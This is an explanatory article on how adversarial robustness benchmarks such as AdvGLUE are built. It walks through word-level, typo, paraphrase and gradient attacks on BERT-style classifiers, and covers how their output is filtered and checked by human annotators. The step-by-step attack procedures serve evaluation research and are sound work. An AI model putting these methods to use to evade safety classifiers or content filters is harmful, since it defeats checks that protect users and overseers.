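# Building adversarial robustness benchmarks for language models from attacked NLP datasets

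## What an attacked test set is and where the idea came from

A robustness benchmark for language models is a set of test items for checking whether small edits in wording change a model's answers. One way to build one is to start with sentences that people have already labelled for an ordinary task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A program edits each sentence, trying one change after another, until a model gives the wrong label. People then check whether the original label still fits the edited sentence. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test set, AdvGLUE, built mostly this way.

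One AdvGLUE item began as a sentence from a film review, labeled positive, in which the "primitive force of this film seems to bubble up" from the collective memory of the combatants. The attack changed only one letter, turning "bubble" into "bybble". A reader can easily correct the misspelling and still recognize the sentence as praise. AdvGLUE includes an automatically edited sentence only if at least four of five paid annotators agree on a label and that label matches the original. However, the edit changed the predictions of three classifiers from positive to negative: BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018; RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same design but longer training; and a group of RoBERTa models used together.

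In this case, the original line with its label is the source example, and the line with the typo is the attacked example. BERT and RoBERTa were the surrogate models, which are the models the attack ran against while the test set was being built. They stand in for whatever models people will want to test later. An attacked example transfers when an edit found against one model also causes an error in another, as "bybble" did.

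Let *x* be a source example with correct label *y*, *f* a model and *A* an attack. The attack succeeds when *f*(*x*) = *y* but *f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y*. This condition ignores how people would label *A*(*x*), so a program could meet it by rewriting praise as criticism, which changes the correct label. An attacked example must therefore also be valid, meaning that people still give *A*(*x*) the label *y*.

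### The five GLUE tasks

AdvGLUE takes its source examples from five of the tasks in GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine existing English datasets into one benchmark with a common leaderboard. Entrants run their model on the test items and upload its answers to a website for scoring. The correct labels for some of the datasets have never been public.

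| Task | What the model has to decide | Labels | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Whether a sentence is favourable | positive, negative | Film reviews |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Whether two questions mean the same | equivalent, not equivalent | Quora, a question-and-answer website |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, false or neither | entailment, contradiction, neutral | Ten sources, among them fiction, transcribed speech and government reports |
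| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | true, false | Wikipedia |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Whether one sentence follows from another | entailment, not entailment | News and Wikipedia |

Random guessing gets about a third of the MNLI items right and half of the items in the other four tasks, so a low score may be no better than guessing. MNLI has two parts, and results are often listed separately for each. The "matched" part draws on the same kinds of text as the training data, and the "mismatched" part draws on other kinds.

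Wang, Xu and colleagues left out CoLA, another GLUE task, which requires a model to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, because they found no well-defined automatic attack for it. Such an attack is hard to define because a typo or a clumsy synonym can change the correct answer. They also left out WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, because it has too few items.

An attack program needs the correct label to recognise an error, so AdvGLUE uses GLUE's development sets, the labelled items GLUE publishes for checking a model before submission. It includes the whole development set for SST-2 and RTE and samples 1,000 cases from the larger ones.

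### Earlier tests

The idea of attacking a classifier with altered inputs came to language from computer vision, where researchers had found that noise too faint to see could change a model's answer. Text has no equivalent of faint noise, since changing one word of a paragraph can reverse its meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) considered automatic paraphrase too imprecise to rely on, so they added a sentence to the original text and left the rest unchanged.

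Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a passage from the paragraph. One question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. When they added a final sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading model of the time answered Jeff Dean. For tests of this sort, they required that a person still judge the original answer correct and that the altered item stay close to its source. AdvGLUE keeps both conditions.

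They also gave the test in two ways. AddSent is an adaptive attack, meaning that it runs anew against each model under evaluation. It tried up to five human-approved sentences on the model and kept whichever produced the worst answer. AddOneSent produced a fixed test set by choosing one approved sentence at random and giving it to every model. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. Some of that ten-point difference does not come from the models' weaknesses, because searching for the worst of several tries also collects ordinary slips. Human readers lost 13.1 points under AddSent and only 3.4 under AddOneSent.

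Some attacks transferred to other models much better than others. AddAny, a cruder program, appended ten-word strings of gibberish tuned to one model. Strings tuned to Match-LSTM cut that model's score from 71.4 to 7.6, but three other models still scored between 54 and 61 on them. AddSent's grammatical sentences transferred better. Those chosen against Match-LSTM reduced its score to 27.3 and left the other three models between 33 and 41. An attack that sharply lowers the score of the model it was tuned to may therefore be a fairly mild test for other models.

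Distracting sentences are less suitable for natural language inference, the task in MNLI, because an extra sentence can change what follows from the premise. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by adding a tautology, "and true is true", to the end of each hypothesis, which leaves its truth and therefore its label unchanged. The accuracy of the best model they had studied fell from 74.2 percent to 47.2 percent on matched MNLI items. With "and false is not true", which contains a strong negation word, it fell to 39.5 percent, not far above guessing. They chose these phrases after reading the model's earlier mistakes, many of which involved overlapping words or a stray "not".

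*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned such tests into a general method, CheckList, in which the tester lists the abilities a task requires and writes templates or simple edits to test each one. Some edits, such as adding a random web address to a tweet, should not change the model's prediction. Swapping two neighbouring characters at random in tweets about airlines changed only 5.2 percent of BERT's sentiment predictions and 3.8 percent of RoBERTa's. Random typos are mostly harmless, which helps to explain why attack programs search for typos that do change the prediction, such as "bybble" in AdvGLUE.

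People can also do the searching. To build the ANLI dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) showed paid writers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then verified the labels. After each round the team trained a stronger model and started over, for three rounds in all. BERT, the first-round surrogate, scores zero on the first-round test set because the set contains only items it got wrong. RoBERTa, with the same training data, scores 47.6 percent, but that difference doesn't measure how much more robust RoBERTa is.

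### The case for one fixed test set

By 2020 many attack programs existed, and toolkits had begun to collect them. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) put sixteen attacks into one software package, so that anyone could run them on their own model with a single command. They complained that published attacks were hard to compare because each team had used different data and victim models.

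Morris and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of attack matters. A small sentiment classifier labelled 77.3 percent of unedited SST-2 items correctly. Its accuracy was 64.57 percent under an attack called HotFlip and 2.23 percent under another called TextFooler, and a team could report either number in good faith. The measured benefit of a defence also depends on the attack. When the researchers trained the classifier on the output of a third attack, DeepWordBug, its accuracy against DeepWordBug rose from 23.46 to 44.74 percent, but its accuracy against TextFooler reached only 13.42 percent.

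Comparisons between attacks had the same problem. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than the developers of an older program, GeneticAttack, because TextFooler had looser limits on permissible edits. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) held both programs to the same limits in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, GeneticAttack's search was more successful.

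Before AdvGLUE, several groups had published training methods meant to make language models robust, but each group chose its own tests. The SMART and ALUM papers tested mainly on human-written sets such as ANLI, whereas the InfoBERT paper used automatic attacks. Each group could show an improvement, but no one could tell which method was best or which attacks still worked against all of them. AdvGLUE was meant to fill this gap.

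Wang, Xu and colleagues argued that agreeing on a toolkit and a list of attacks is not enough, because nobody checks what the toolkit produces. They cite a finding that as few as 65.5 percent of attacked sentences may be valid. If so, more than a third carry the wrong label, and a model that interprets them sensibly is scored as wrong. Human-written sets avoid this problem, but they are slow to produce, and templates written for one task seldom fit another. A fixed set made by automatic attacks is a compromise, since people need to check the sentences only once. An adaptive attack generates new sentences for every model, so people would have to check them again each time.

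A fixed test set is also practical, because it requires only a model's answers, with no access to the model's internals and no long search. Its items can be kept hidden from developers, too. GLUE's entrants run the test items themselves, but the AdvGLUE team asked developers to submit their models and ran them on items the developers had never seen. The team later published the test set with its annotations, in January 2024.

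There is a serious case against relying on fixed test sets. Nie and colleagues built ANLI in rounds because they expected any static benchmark to become too easy, and they wanted one that got harder as models improved. Research in computer vision also supports this case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses "adaptive attack" in a stricter sense than the one above, to mean an attack designed after the defence is complete that exploits knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen published defences they examined, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own developers. They concluded that no one can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. By that standard, even rerunning TextFooler on a new model is a weak test, and a fixed list of sentences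 from 2021 is weaker still. A fixed set is a reasonable way to rank models on equal terms, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do to any one of them.

### From source sentence to score

Construction has four stages, starting with the attack. The builders pick surrogate models, run the attack programs on the source examples and collect every edit that produces an error. The attack success rate is the share of correctly answered source examples that an attack causes the model to get wrong.

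The builders then filter the attacked examples. AdvGLUE keeps an automatically edited sentence only if it also fools the other surrogate models, passes a fidelity filter and then satisfies the human annotators. The fidelity filter automatically checks that the sentence stays close to its source, using the share of words changed or a similarity score. The filter rate is the share of successful attacked examples that the builders discard, and it is above 85 percent for most of AdvGLUE's attacks.

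The AdvGLUE team then assembled the set by merging the surviving examples with items taken or adapted from the earlier work, including ANLI, CheckList, the inference stress tests and the SQuAD distractors. They divided the result into a public development set and a test set. *DecodingTrust* (2023) later built a successor, AdvGLUE++, from the same five tasks and the same sampled source examples. Its surrogates were instruction-tuned models, which are text generators trained further to follow written requests. These models classify a sentence by answering a prompt about it.

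The last step is scoring. Benign accuracy is a model's accuracy on the unedited source examples, robust accuracy is its accuracy on the attacked ones, and the performance drop is benign accuracy minus robust accuracy. The AdvGLUE paper similarly compares models' average scores on GLUE and AdvGLUE. ELECTRA, a model from 2020, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE, a difference of more than 51 points.

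## How automated attacks rewrite a sentence

An attack program needs a definition of success, a list of edits it may make, a set of constraints on the result, and a search procedure that decides which edits to try and in what order. Morris and colleagues built TextAttack around these four parts, so a user can replace one and keep the other three. For example, changing TextFooler's definition of success from "the classifier gives a wrong label" to "every word of the translation has changed" turns it into an attack on translation software.

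An attack on a classifier usually succeeds if it causes any wrong label, though an attacker can also aim for a particular one. The constraints on the rewritten text vary more. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort them into limits on changes in meaning, grammatical errors, and how much of the text may differ, plus a requirement that readers should not suspect tampering. Their examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the meaning constraint, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates the grammar constraint, while "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious.

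The four parts fit together as a constrained search problem, which is also how the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes every attack it covers. Let *T*(*x*) be all the texts that the permitted edits can make from a source example *x*, and let each constraint *C*ᵢ equal 1 when an edited text satisfies it. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the edited texts that satisfy every constraint:

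*S*(*x*) = { *x*′ in *T*(*x*) : *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 for every *i* }

The attack looks for an *x*′ in *S*(*x*) with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*. Since most edits leave the label alone, the program needs some sign of progress, and it normally uses *p*(*y* | *x*′), the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In effect it solves

minimise *p*(*y* | *x*′) subject to *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

and stops as soon as the label flips. The main constraint is often Sim(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *ε*, where Sim is an automatic similarity score and *ε* a threshold that the attacker sets. A program cannot compute validity, so the similarity score stands in for people's judgement, and an attack damages meaning wherever the two come apart.

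Trying every *x*′ is impractical. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports a substitution method that offers about eleven replacements per word on SST-2. With that method, a sentence with eight replaceable words has 12⁸ versions, or about 430 million, including the original.

Attacks also differ in the access they need to the model. A black-box attack only submits texts and reads the output. Nearly all the programs below need that output to include probabilities, because a label alone doesn't show whether an edit has brought the attack closer to success. A white-box attack also needs the model's internal parameters to compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the probability of the correct label. Benchmark builders who run surrogate models on their own machines have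 both kinds of access.

### Ranking the words

Many word-level attacks begin by finding the words on which the model's answer depends. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), deletes each word *w* in turn and measures its importance *I*(*w*) by how far the probability of the correct label falls:

*I*(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *w*)

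If the deletion alone changes the prediction to another label *y*′, the program adds the amount by which *y*′ has gained:

*I*(*w*) = [*p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *w*)] + [*p*(*y*′ | *x* without *w*) − *p*(*y*′ | *x*)]

Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0 to 11.5 percent. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3 percent. The model's answers evidently depend on a few words in each review, so an attack that finds those words doesn't need to change the others.

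### Typos

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a classifier's vocabulary is far smaller than the set of possible letter strings. A misspelt word usually falls outside that vocabulary, and many models then treat it as unknown. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into fragments, which may carry little information about the intended word.

The original program had four character edits and one word swap. When Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE, they left out the word swap and split one of the character edits in two, which gives five kinds of typo.

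| Edit | Limit in AdvGLUE | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | Words of fewer than six characters | huge → hu ge |
| Delete a character | None | foolish → folish |
| Replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard | None | film → filn |
| Replace a character with a look-alike | None | foolish → fo0lish |
| Swap two characters | Words of more than four characters | matching → mathcing |

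TextBugger inserts a space only into short words because a longer word might split into two real ones. For each important word, it generates the possible typos, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and moves to the next word until the prediction changes. The attack fails if the similarity score drops below the threshold. The black-box version first ranks whole sentences, which saves time on long documents, and then ranks the words inside them by the effect of deleting each one. The white-box version ranks words by gradient.

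One or two typos usually do little harm to meaning, but many typos can, as can a single typo in a string where every character matters, such as a web address. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a competing attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59 percent of words on average and altered 97.67 percent of the web addresses in a set of tweets. It concludes that TextBugger's success rate is an overestimate. These results come from a competitor's tests, and the share of words changed depends on the text. For long film reviews, Jin and colleagues list only 6.9 percent. A success rate for TextBugger means little without the share of words it changed.

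### Synonyms from word embeddings

TextFooler replaces important words with whole words of similar meaning. It finds them through word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Ordinary embeddings have an awkward property for this purpose: "worst" and "better" can be near neighbours, because they turn up in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler therefore uses a set of embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. After the ranking it discards stop words, such as "the" and "when", and goes down the list as follows:

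1. Take the most important remaining word and find its 50 nearest neighbours, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they match.
2. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the earlier text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. Discard candidates that fall below the sentence threshold.
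4. Ask the target model for its prediction on each surviving version. If any version changes the label, output the one most similar to the source and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that gives the correct label its lowest probability, and return to step 1 with the next word.

For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept the 50 candidates and the word threshold of 0.7, but raised the threshold to 0.8 for sentiment analysis to get closer synonyms.

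The source example "A clever and moving film" has the label positive. The numbers in this example are invented. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.97 and "negative" 0.03. Deleting each word in turn gives the following ranking.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| clever | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| and | 0.96 | 0.01 |
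| a | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Deleting "moving" makes the prediction negative, so the second formula applies: (0.97 − 0.41) + (0.59 − 0.03) = 1.12. The program drops "a" and "and" as stop words and begins with "moving". Among its neighbours, "move" fails the part-of-speech check and "relocating" fails the sentence check. The remaining candidates, "touching", "stirring" and "shifting", give "positive" probabilities of 0.94, 0.90 and 0.58. None changes the label, so the program keeps "shifting", which has the lowest probability, and goes on to "clever". Here "ingenious" gives 0.61, "smart" 0.55, "crafty" 0.44 and "cunning" 0.39. Both "crafty" and "cunning" make the prediction negative. If "crafty" leaves the sentence closer to the source, the program outputs "A crafty and shifting film". It has queried the model thirteen times: once for the source, five times for deletions and seven times for candidates.

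The example also shows how this family of attacks damages meaning. "Touching" was the right synonym for "moving", but it was rejected in step 5 because it barely changed the model's answer. "Shifting" matches "moving" only in the sense of changing place. As long as no candidate flips the label, the procedure favours the substitute that conveys the least praise.

Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler had turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and a man who was "biking" into one who "is motorcycle". A swap that preserves the correct label in one task can change it in another. In an entailment task, if the premise mentions a kid running, changing the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the premise doesn't say the kid is a girl. In a worse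 case, reported by Morris and colleagues, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

The sentence check should catch such cases and sometimes does. In a remark about animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the check and with "affective" with it. The check has much less effect on short texts. When Jin and colleagues removed it, the average similarity score for film reviews fell from 0.65 to 0.58, but the score for the inference pairs of SNLI, whose edited sentences average eight words, fell only from 0.45 to 0.44. They explain that the encoder is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences that short, which is a concern for the inference tasks in AdvGLUE. The published pseudocode also compares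 each new version with the partly edited sentence, although the accompanying text describes a comparison with the source. If the program follows the pseudocode, several small losses of meaning can add up without any one of them failing the check.

### Substitutes from a language model

An embedding gives "moving" the same neighbours in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its candidates from BERT, which also uses the surrounding words. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, so it can propose words for any position in a sentence.

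The program first ranks the words much as TextFooler does, but it replaces each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it. It then gives BERT the complete sentence and collects the most likely words for each position. Hiding the word would lose its meaning, since nothing in "I like the ___" favors "cat" over "dog". The program tries the candidates for the most important word, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word until the predicted label changes. AdvGLUE uses 48 candidates per word and a similarity threshold of 0.4. Because BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, the program also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, which the original version does only for sentiment tasks.

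Using the context makes the attack's output more fluent. It also makes the attack more efficient, since a single pass through BERT yields candidates for the whole sentence. On long film reviews, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4 percent, using 454 queries per review and changing 4.4 percent of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6 percent, using 1,134 queries and changing 6.1 percent of the words. Both are black-box attacks that use the classifier's output probabilities.

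The attack typically damages a sentence by substituting a word that fits but means something different. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some candidate replacements are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. In one of their examples, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which is odd but still praise. In another, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", a change that matters because inference questions often depend on quantities. The altered sentence may not be fluent either. An AdvGLUE item from this attack describes an idea as "far smaller funny than the original", where the reviewer had written "less".

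### Substitutes from a dictionary of meanings

SememePSO, an attack by Zang and colleagues, finds replacement words using HowNet. In this database, linguists have described more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using a set of about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. The attack can replace one word with another if both are the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. This rule produces many more candidates than a thesaurus does. For "pie", the thesaurus WordNet produced none, while HowNet produced cheese, popcorn, ham, pizza, chocolate and dozens more.

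With so many candidates, changing one word at a time may miss combinations that work together. SememePSO uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method inspired by flocking birds. AdvGLUE runs it with a population of 60. Each member of the population, or particle, is a version of the sentence, and it starts as the source with one word replaced at random. In each round the program does the following:

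- It scores every version by the probability of the wrong label it is aiming for, and stops if the model now predicts that label.
- It records the best version that each particle has reached so far and the best that any particle has reached.
- It moves each particle by copying some words from its own best version and some from the overall best. The chance of a move towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the rounds pass, while the chance of a move towards the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The swarm therefore explores widely at first and later gathers around the most promising sentence.
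- It may then replace another word at random, with probability max(0, 1 − 2*m*), where *m* is the share of words that already differ from the source. Once half the words have changed, these random replacements stop.

The attack is black-box, but it needs many queries. Morris and colleagues reduced their test from 1,000 long film reviews to 100 because population-based attacks such as this one took more than four days to finish the full sample.

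HowNet's categories are broad, so a replacement may belong to the same category without being a synonym. Changing "pie" to "cheese" usually leaves a sentiment label correct, but it changes the meaning of a claim about what somebody ate. Attacks also mix up word senses, as in an AdvGLUE item that replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about people who have "influenced your life the most."

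### Following the gradient

CompAttack, which the AdvGLUE team implemented for the benchmark, combines the three sources of edits: typos, entries in a knowledge base such as WordNet, and words that BERT treats as similar in context. It is a white-box attack. It adds a change *e*\* to the numbers that represent the words, and uses gradients to minimise

*L*(*e*\*) = ‖*e*\*‖ₚ + *c* · *g*(*x*′)

The first term is the size of the change. The second, *g*(*x*′), measures how far the attack is from its goal, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. Most lists of numbers do not correspond to any word, so CompAttack keeps the changed representation close to the representations of the permitted replacements.

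The first term is meant to keep the number of changed words small, but CompAttack can still make any mistake that its sources of edits allow, such as using a word in the wrong sense. Wang and colleagues use the "bybble" sentence as their example of the attack. SemAttack, which members of the same team published in 2022, optimises over the same three sources of edits in much the same way and replaces CompAttack in AdvGLUE++. The surrogate in AdvGLUE++ generates text, so the objective has to be rewritten in terms of the words the surrogate produces.

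### Rewriting whole sentences

Sentence-level attacks change the structure of a sentence or add to it. SCPN, a paraphrase program from 2018, takes a sentence and a template for the paraphrase's grammatical structure. One network expands the template into a full parse, and a second writes a paraphrase to fit it. AdvGLUE uses the ten most frequent templates from a corpus of 50 million paraphrases. An attacker can generate the paraphrases without access to the model under attack, and needs its answers only to find which paraphrases fool it.

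T3 needs full access to the model it attacks. It is built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it, in this case using the sentence's grammatical tree. For AdvGLUE, T3 changes the numbers at the root of the tree by following the gradient for up to 100 steps per round, then decodes the result into a new sentence. In one item, the only visible change is from "has" to "had" in "Jobs has never really let this idea go".

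AdvFever rewrites sentences by rule and needs no access to the model. Its 23 templates, written for fact-checking systems, each turn a common sentence pattern into a supposedly equivalent one.

Wang and colleagues write that sentence-level attacks tend to have better linguistic quality than word-level ones, but their own examples are mixed. In one, a reviewer bets that the video game is more fun than the film. AdvFever's template fit the pattern of this sentence but not its grammar, so the rewritten version begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film" and then gives the film's name as "i 'll bet the video game".

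Paraphrasing can also change a fact. One syntactic attack in AdvGLUE started with the question "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?", which was paired with the same question about age 24 and labelled not equivalent. The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now give the same age, so a model has good reason to answer "equivalent", but AdvGLUE counts that answer as an error.

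Distraction attacks add text without changing the original words. AdvGLUE adds one of the stress tests' two tautologies to the hypothesis, or repeats "and true is true" five times. It also adds randomly generated web addresses and user handles, a method taken from CheckList. The additions don't depend on the model, so these attacks need no probabilities, gradients or search. They are also the least likely to change the correct label. The result can be clumsy, as in "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics and true is true." AdvGLUE does not use distractions on QQP, where adding text to one question could affect whether the two mean the same.

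### Better search or looser constraints

Developers usually introduce a new attack by showing that it succeeds more often than older ones. Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with GeneticAttack, a 2018 synonym attack that keeps a population of edited sentences and repeatedly combines the most successful ones. They reported that TextFooler succeeded on 99.7 percent of long film reviews and 95.8 percent of SNLI items, while GeneticAttack succeeded on 97.0 and 70.0 percent. Morris and colleagues compared the two programs and showed that TextFooler's lead came from looser constraints. By their account, TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity of only 0.5, lower than the published 0.7, while GeneticAttack required 0.75.

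They ran both search methods against the same BERT classifier on 1,000 short movie reviews, first under TextFooler's constraints and then under much tighter ones. The tighter constraints required a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, thresholds they chose with the help of human ratings. These constraints also ruled out any edit in which a grammar checker found a new error.

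| Constraints | Search method | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| Tightened | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| Tightened | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

GeneticAttack's search did better both times, but the choice of search method mattered much less than the constraints. Changing the search under the same constraints moved the success rate by at most 3.9 points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by more than 80. TextFooler's search is faster because it needs less than a fortieth as many queries.

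Most of the fall in attack success came from the threshold on word similarity. When the researchers removed that threshold and kept the rest of the tightened set, success on the same kind of reviews rose from 10.6 to 52.9 percent. Removing the sentence check instead raised it to 28.7 percent, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 11.6 percent.

Zang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they loosened the constraints of a rival genetic attack. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2 to 83.5 percent, but the share of its successful examples that annotators judged valid fell from 74.5 to 56.5 percent. Their experiments also show that the search method can matter a good deal. With the same WordNet synonyms on the same task, greedy search succeeded 64.6 percent of the time and particle swarm search 80.9 percent.

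A weak search can make a model look safer than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) run attacks of this kind on models that rank search results and models that score chatbot answers during training. Their search considers 256 edited texts at each step for up to 512 steps, and they report that smaller budgets can make robustness seem misleadingly strong.

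The AdvGLUE team mostly used the default settings from each attack's developers, which differ in how many candidates they allow and how close a substitute must be to the original. Raw success rates therefore don't show which attack has the best search method or has found the most real mistakes.

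## How attacked examples are filtered

TextFooler changed the surrogates' answers on 95.4 percent of the SST-2 sentences they had classified correctly, but only 9.0 percent of those sentences yielded an attacked example that passed AdvGLUE's filters. Most of the other attacks lost a similar share. Most of the discarded examples were removed before anyone read them, so Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the losses supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that attack programs mostly produce bad sentences.

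### Fooling all three surrogates

When an attack fooled one of the three surrogate models, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting example on the other two and kept it only if both also failed. They aimed to find weaknesses that models share and to exclude the quirks of a single model. For instance, BERT and RoBERTa split unfamiliar words differently, so a typo may obscure a word for only one of them. The third surrogate is an ensemble of RoBERTa models, so it probably filters out few examples that have already fooled RoBERTa.

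This filter does not check meaning, and it may favour invalid examples. If an edit turns praise into criticism, all three models are likely to answer "negative" correctly, but the filter counts three errors because the recorded label is still "positive". A valid edit passes only if all three models are actually wrong.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results for unedited test items. It studies AFLite, which repeatedly trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the items they get right. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with 18 different models on four English datasets. The remaining items were harder for every model, but annotators had also disagreed on a disproportionate number of them. Disagreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong, as Phang and colleagues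 point out, but it does make plain accuracy a doubtful measure. The ranking of models could also change depending on which model was used for filtering.

The size of the effect may differ for AdvGLUE, because its filter selects from edited sentences, while AFLite selects from existing ones. In both cases, selecting examples that models get wrong is likely to leave a larger share that people disagree about. This first filter therefore probably gave AdvGLUE's annotators a worse batch of sentences than the attacks had produced on average.

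### Staying close to the source

For word-level attacks, the fidelity filter discards any example in which more than 15 percent of the words have changed. A single change therefore rules out a sentence of six words or fewer, and a sentence with two changes must have at least fourteen words to pass. The "bybble" sentence passes, with one changed word in eighteen. The invented attack that turned "A clever and moving film" into "A crafty and shifting film" would fail, with two changes in five words.

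The rule limits the size of an edit, which is only loosely related to its effect on meaning. Changing "less funny" to "smaller funny" alters one word in fifteen, as would deleting a "not" from a sentence of the same length. Several harmless typos in a short sentence exceed the limit. On RTE, 42.2 percent of TextBugger's successful examples passed the transfer filter but failed this rule, compared with 7.8 percent of TextFooler's.

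Counting words doesn't work for paraphrases, since a good paraphrase may share few words with its source. For sentence-level attacks, Wang and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, based on BERT's representations of the words in context. They kept the highest-scoring examples from each attack but set no minimum score, so a poor example can be kept if the others from that attack score lower. One AdvFever item that passed the filter begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film".

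A later attack uses both measures with fixed limits. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, accept an attacked example *x*′ only if

*h*<sub>word</sub>(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *τ*₁ and *h*<sub>BERT</sub>(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *τ*₂

where *h*<sub>word</sub> is the share of words changed, *h*<sub>BERT</sub> is the BERTScore, and the two thresholds *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the experimenter's choice. If an example fails either test, the program puts the unedited source back in its place. A bad edit therefore counts as no attack at all, and the success rate already reflects the filter. AdvGLUE reports success before filtering and again afterwards.

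### Five workers and four votes

Wang and colleagues hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They based their instructions on those from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which measured how well people do on GLUE. For each task, 100 workers first labelled 20 unedited GLUE examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Workers who got at least 85 percent right could go on to the attacked examples, which paid twice as much. Seventy workers qualified for SST-2, but only 33 for MNLI.

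AdvGLUE's bar of 17 right out of 20 is much stricter than the 65 percent Nangia and Bowman required. They set theirs only to encourage a reasonable effort, because their platform couldn't stop workers from looking up the answers and changing their own. A worker who guessed on a two-label task would pass AdvGLUE's test about once in 800 attempts, so it keeps out people who guess. It is less good at picking out careful workers, because it has only 20 items. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time in the long run would still pass on about two attempts in five.

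Wang and colleagues tested the qualified workers on another 100 unedited examples per task. On MNLI the workers averaged 80.4 percent, below the accuracy required to qualify. Their averages on the other four tasks ranged from 85.6 to 89.2 percent. A majority vote was more accurate than a single worker, but it still differed from the official GLUE label on 5 percent of the SST-2 examples and 15 percent of the MNLI examples. Some of the disagreement over attacked examples therefore comes from hard items, questionable GLUE labels and workers' mistakes rather than from the attack.

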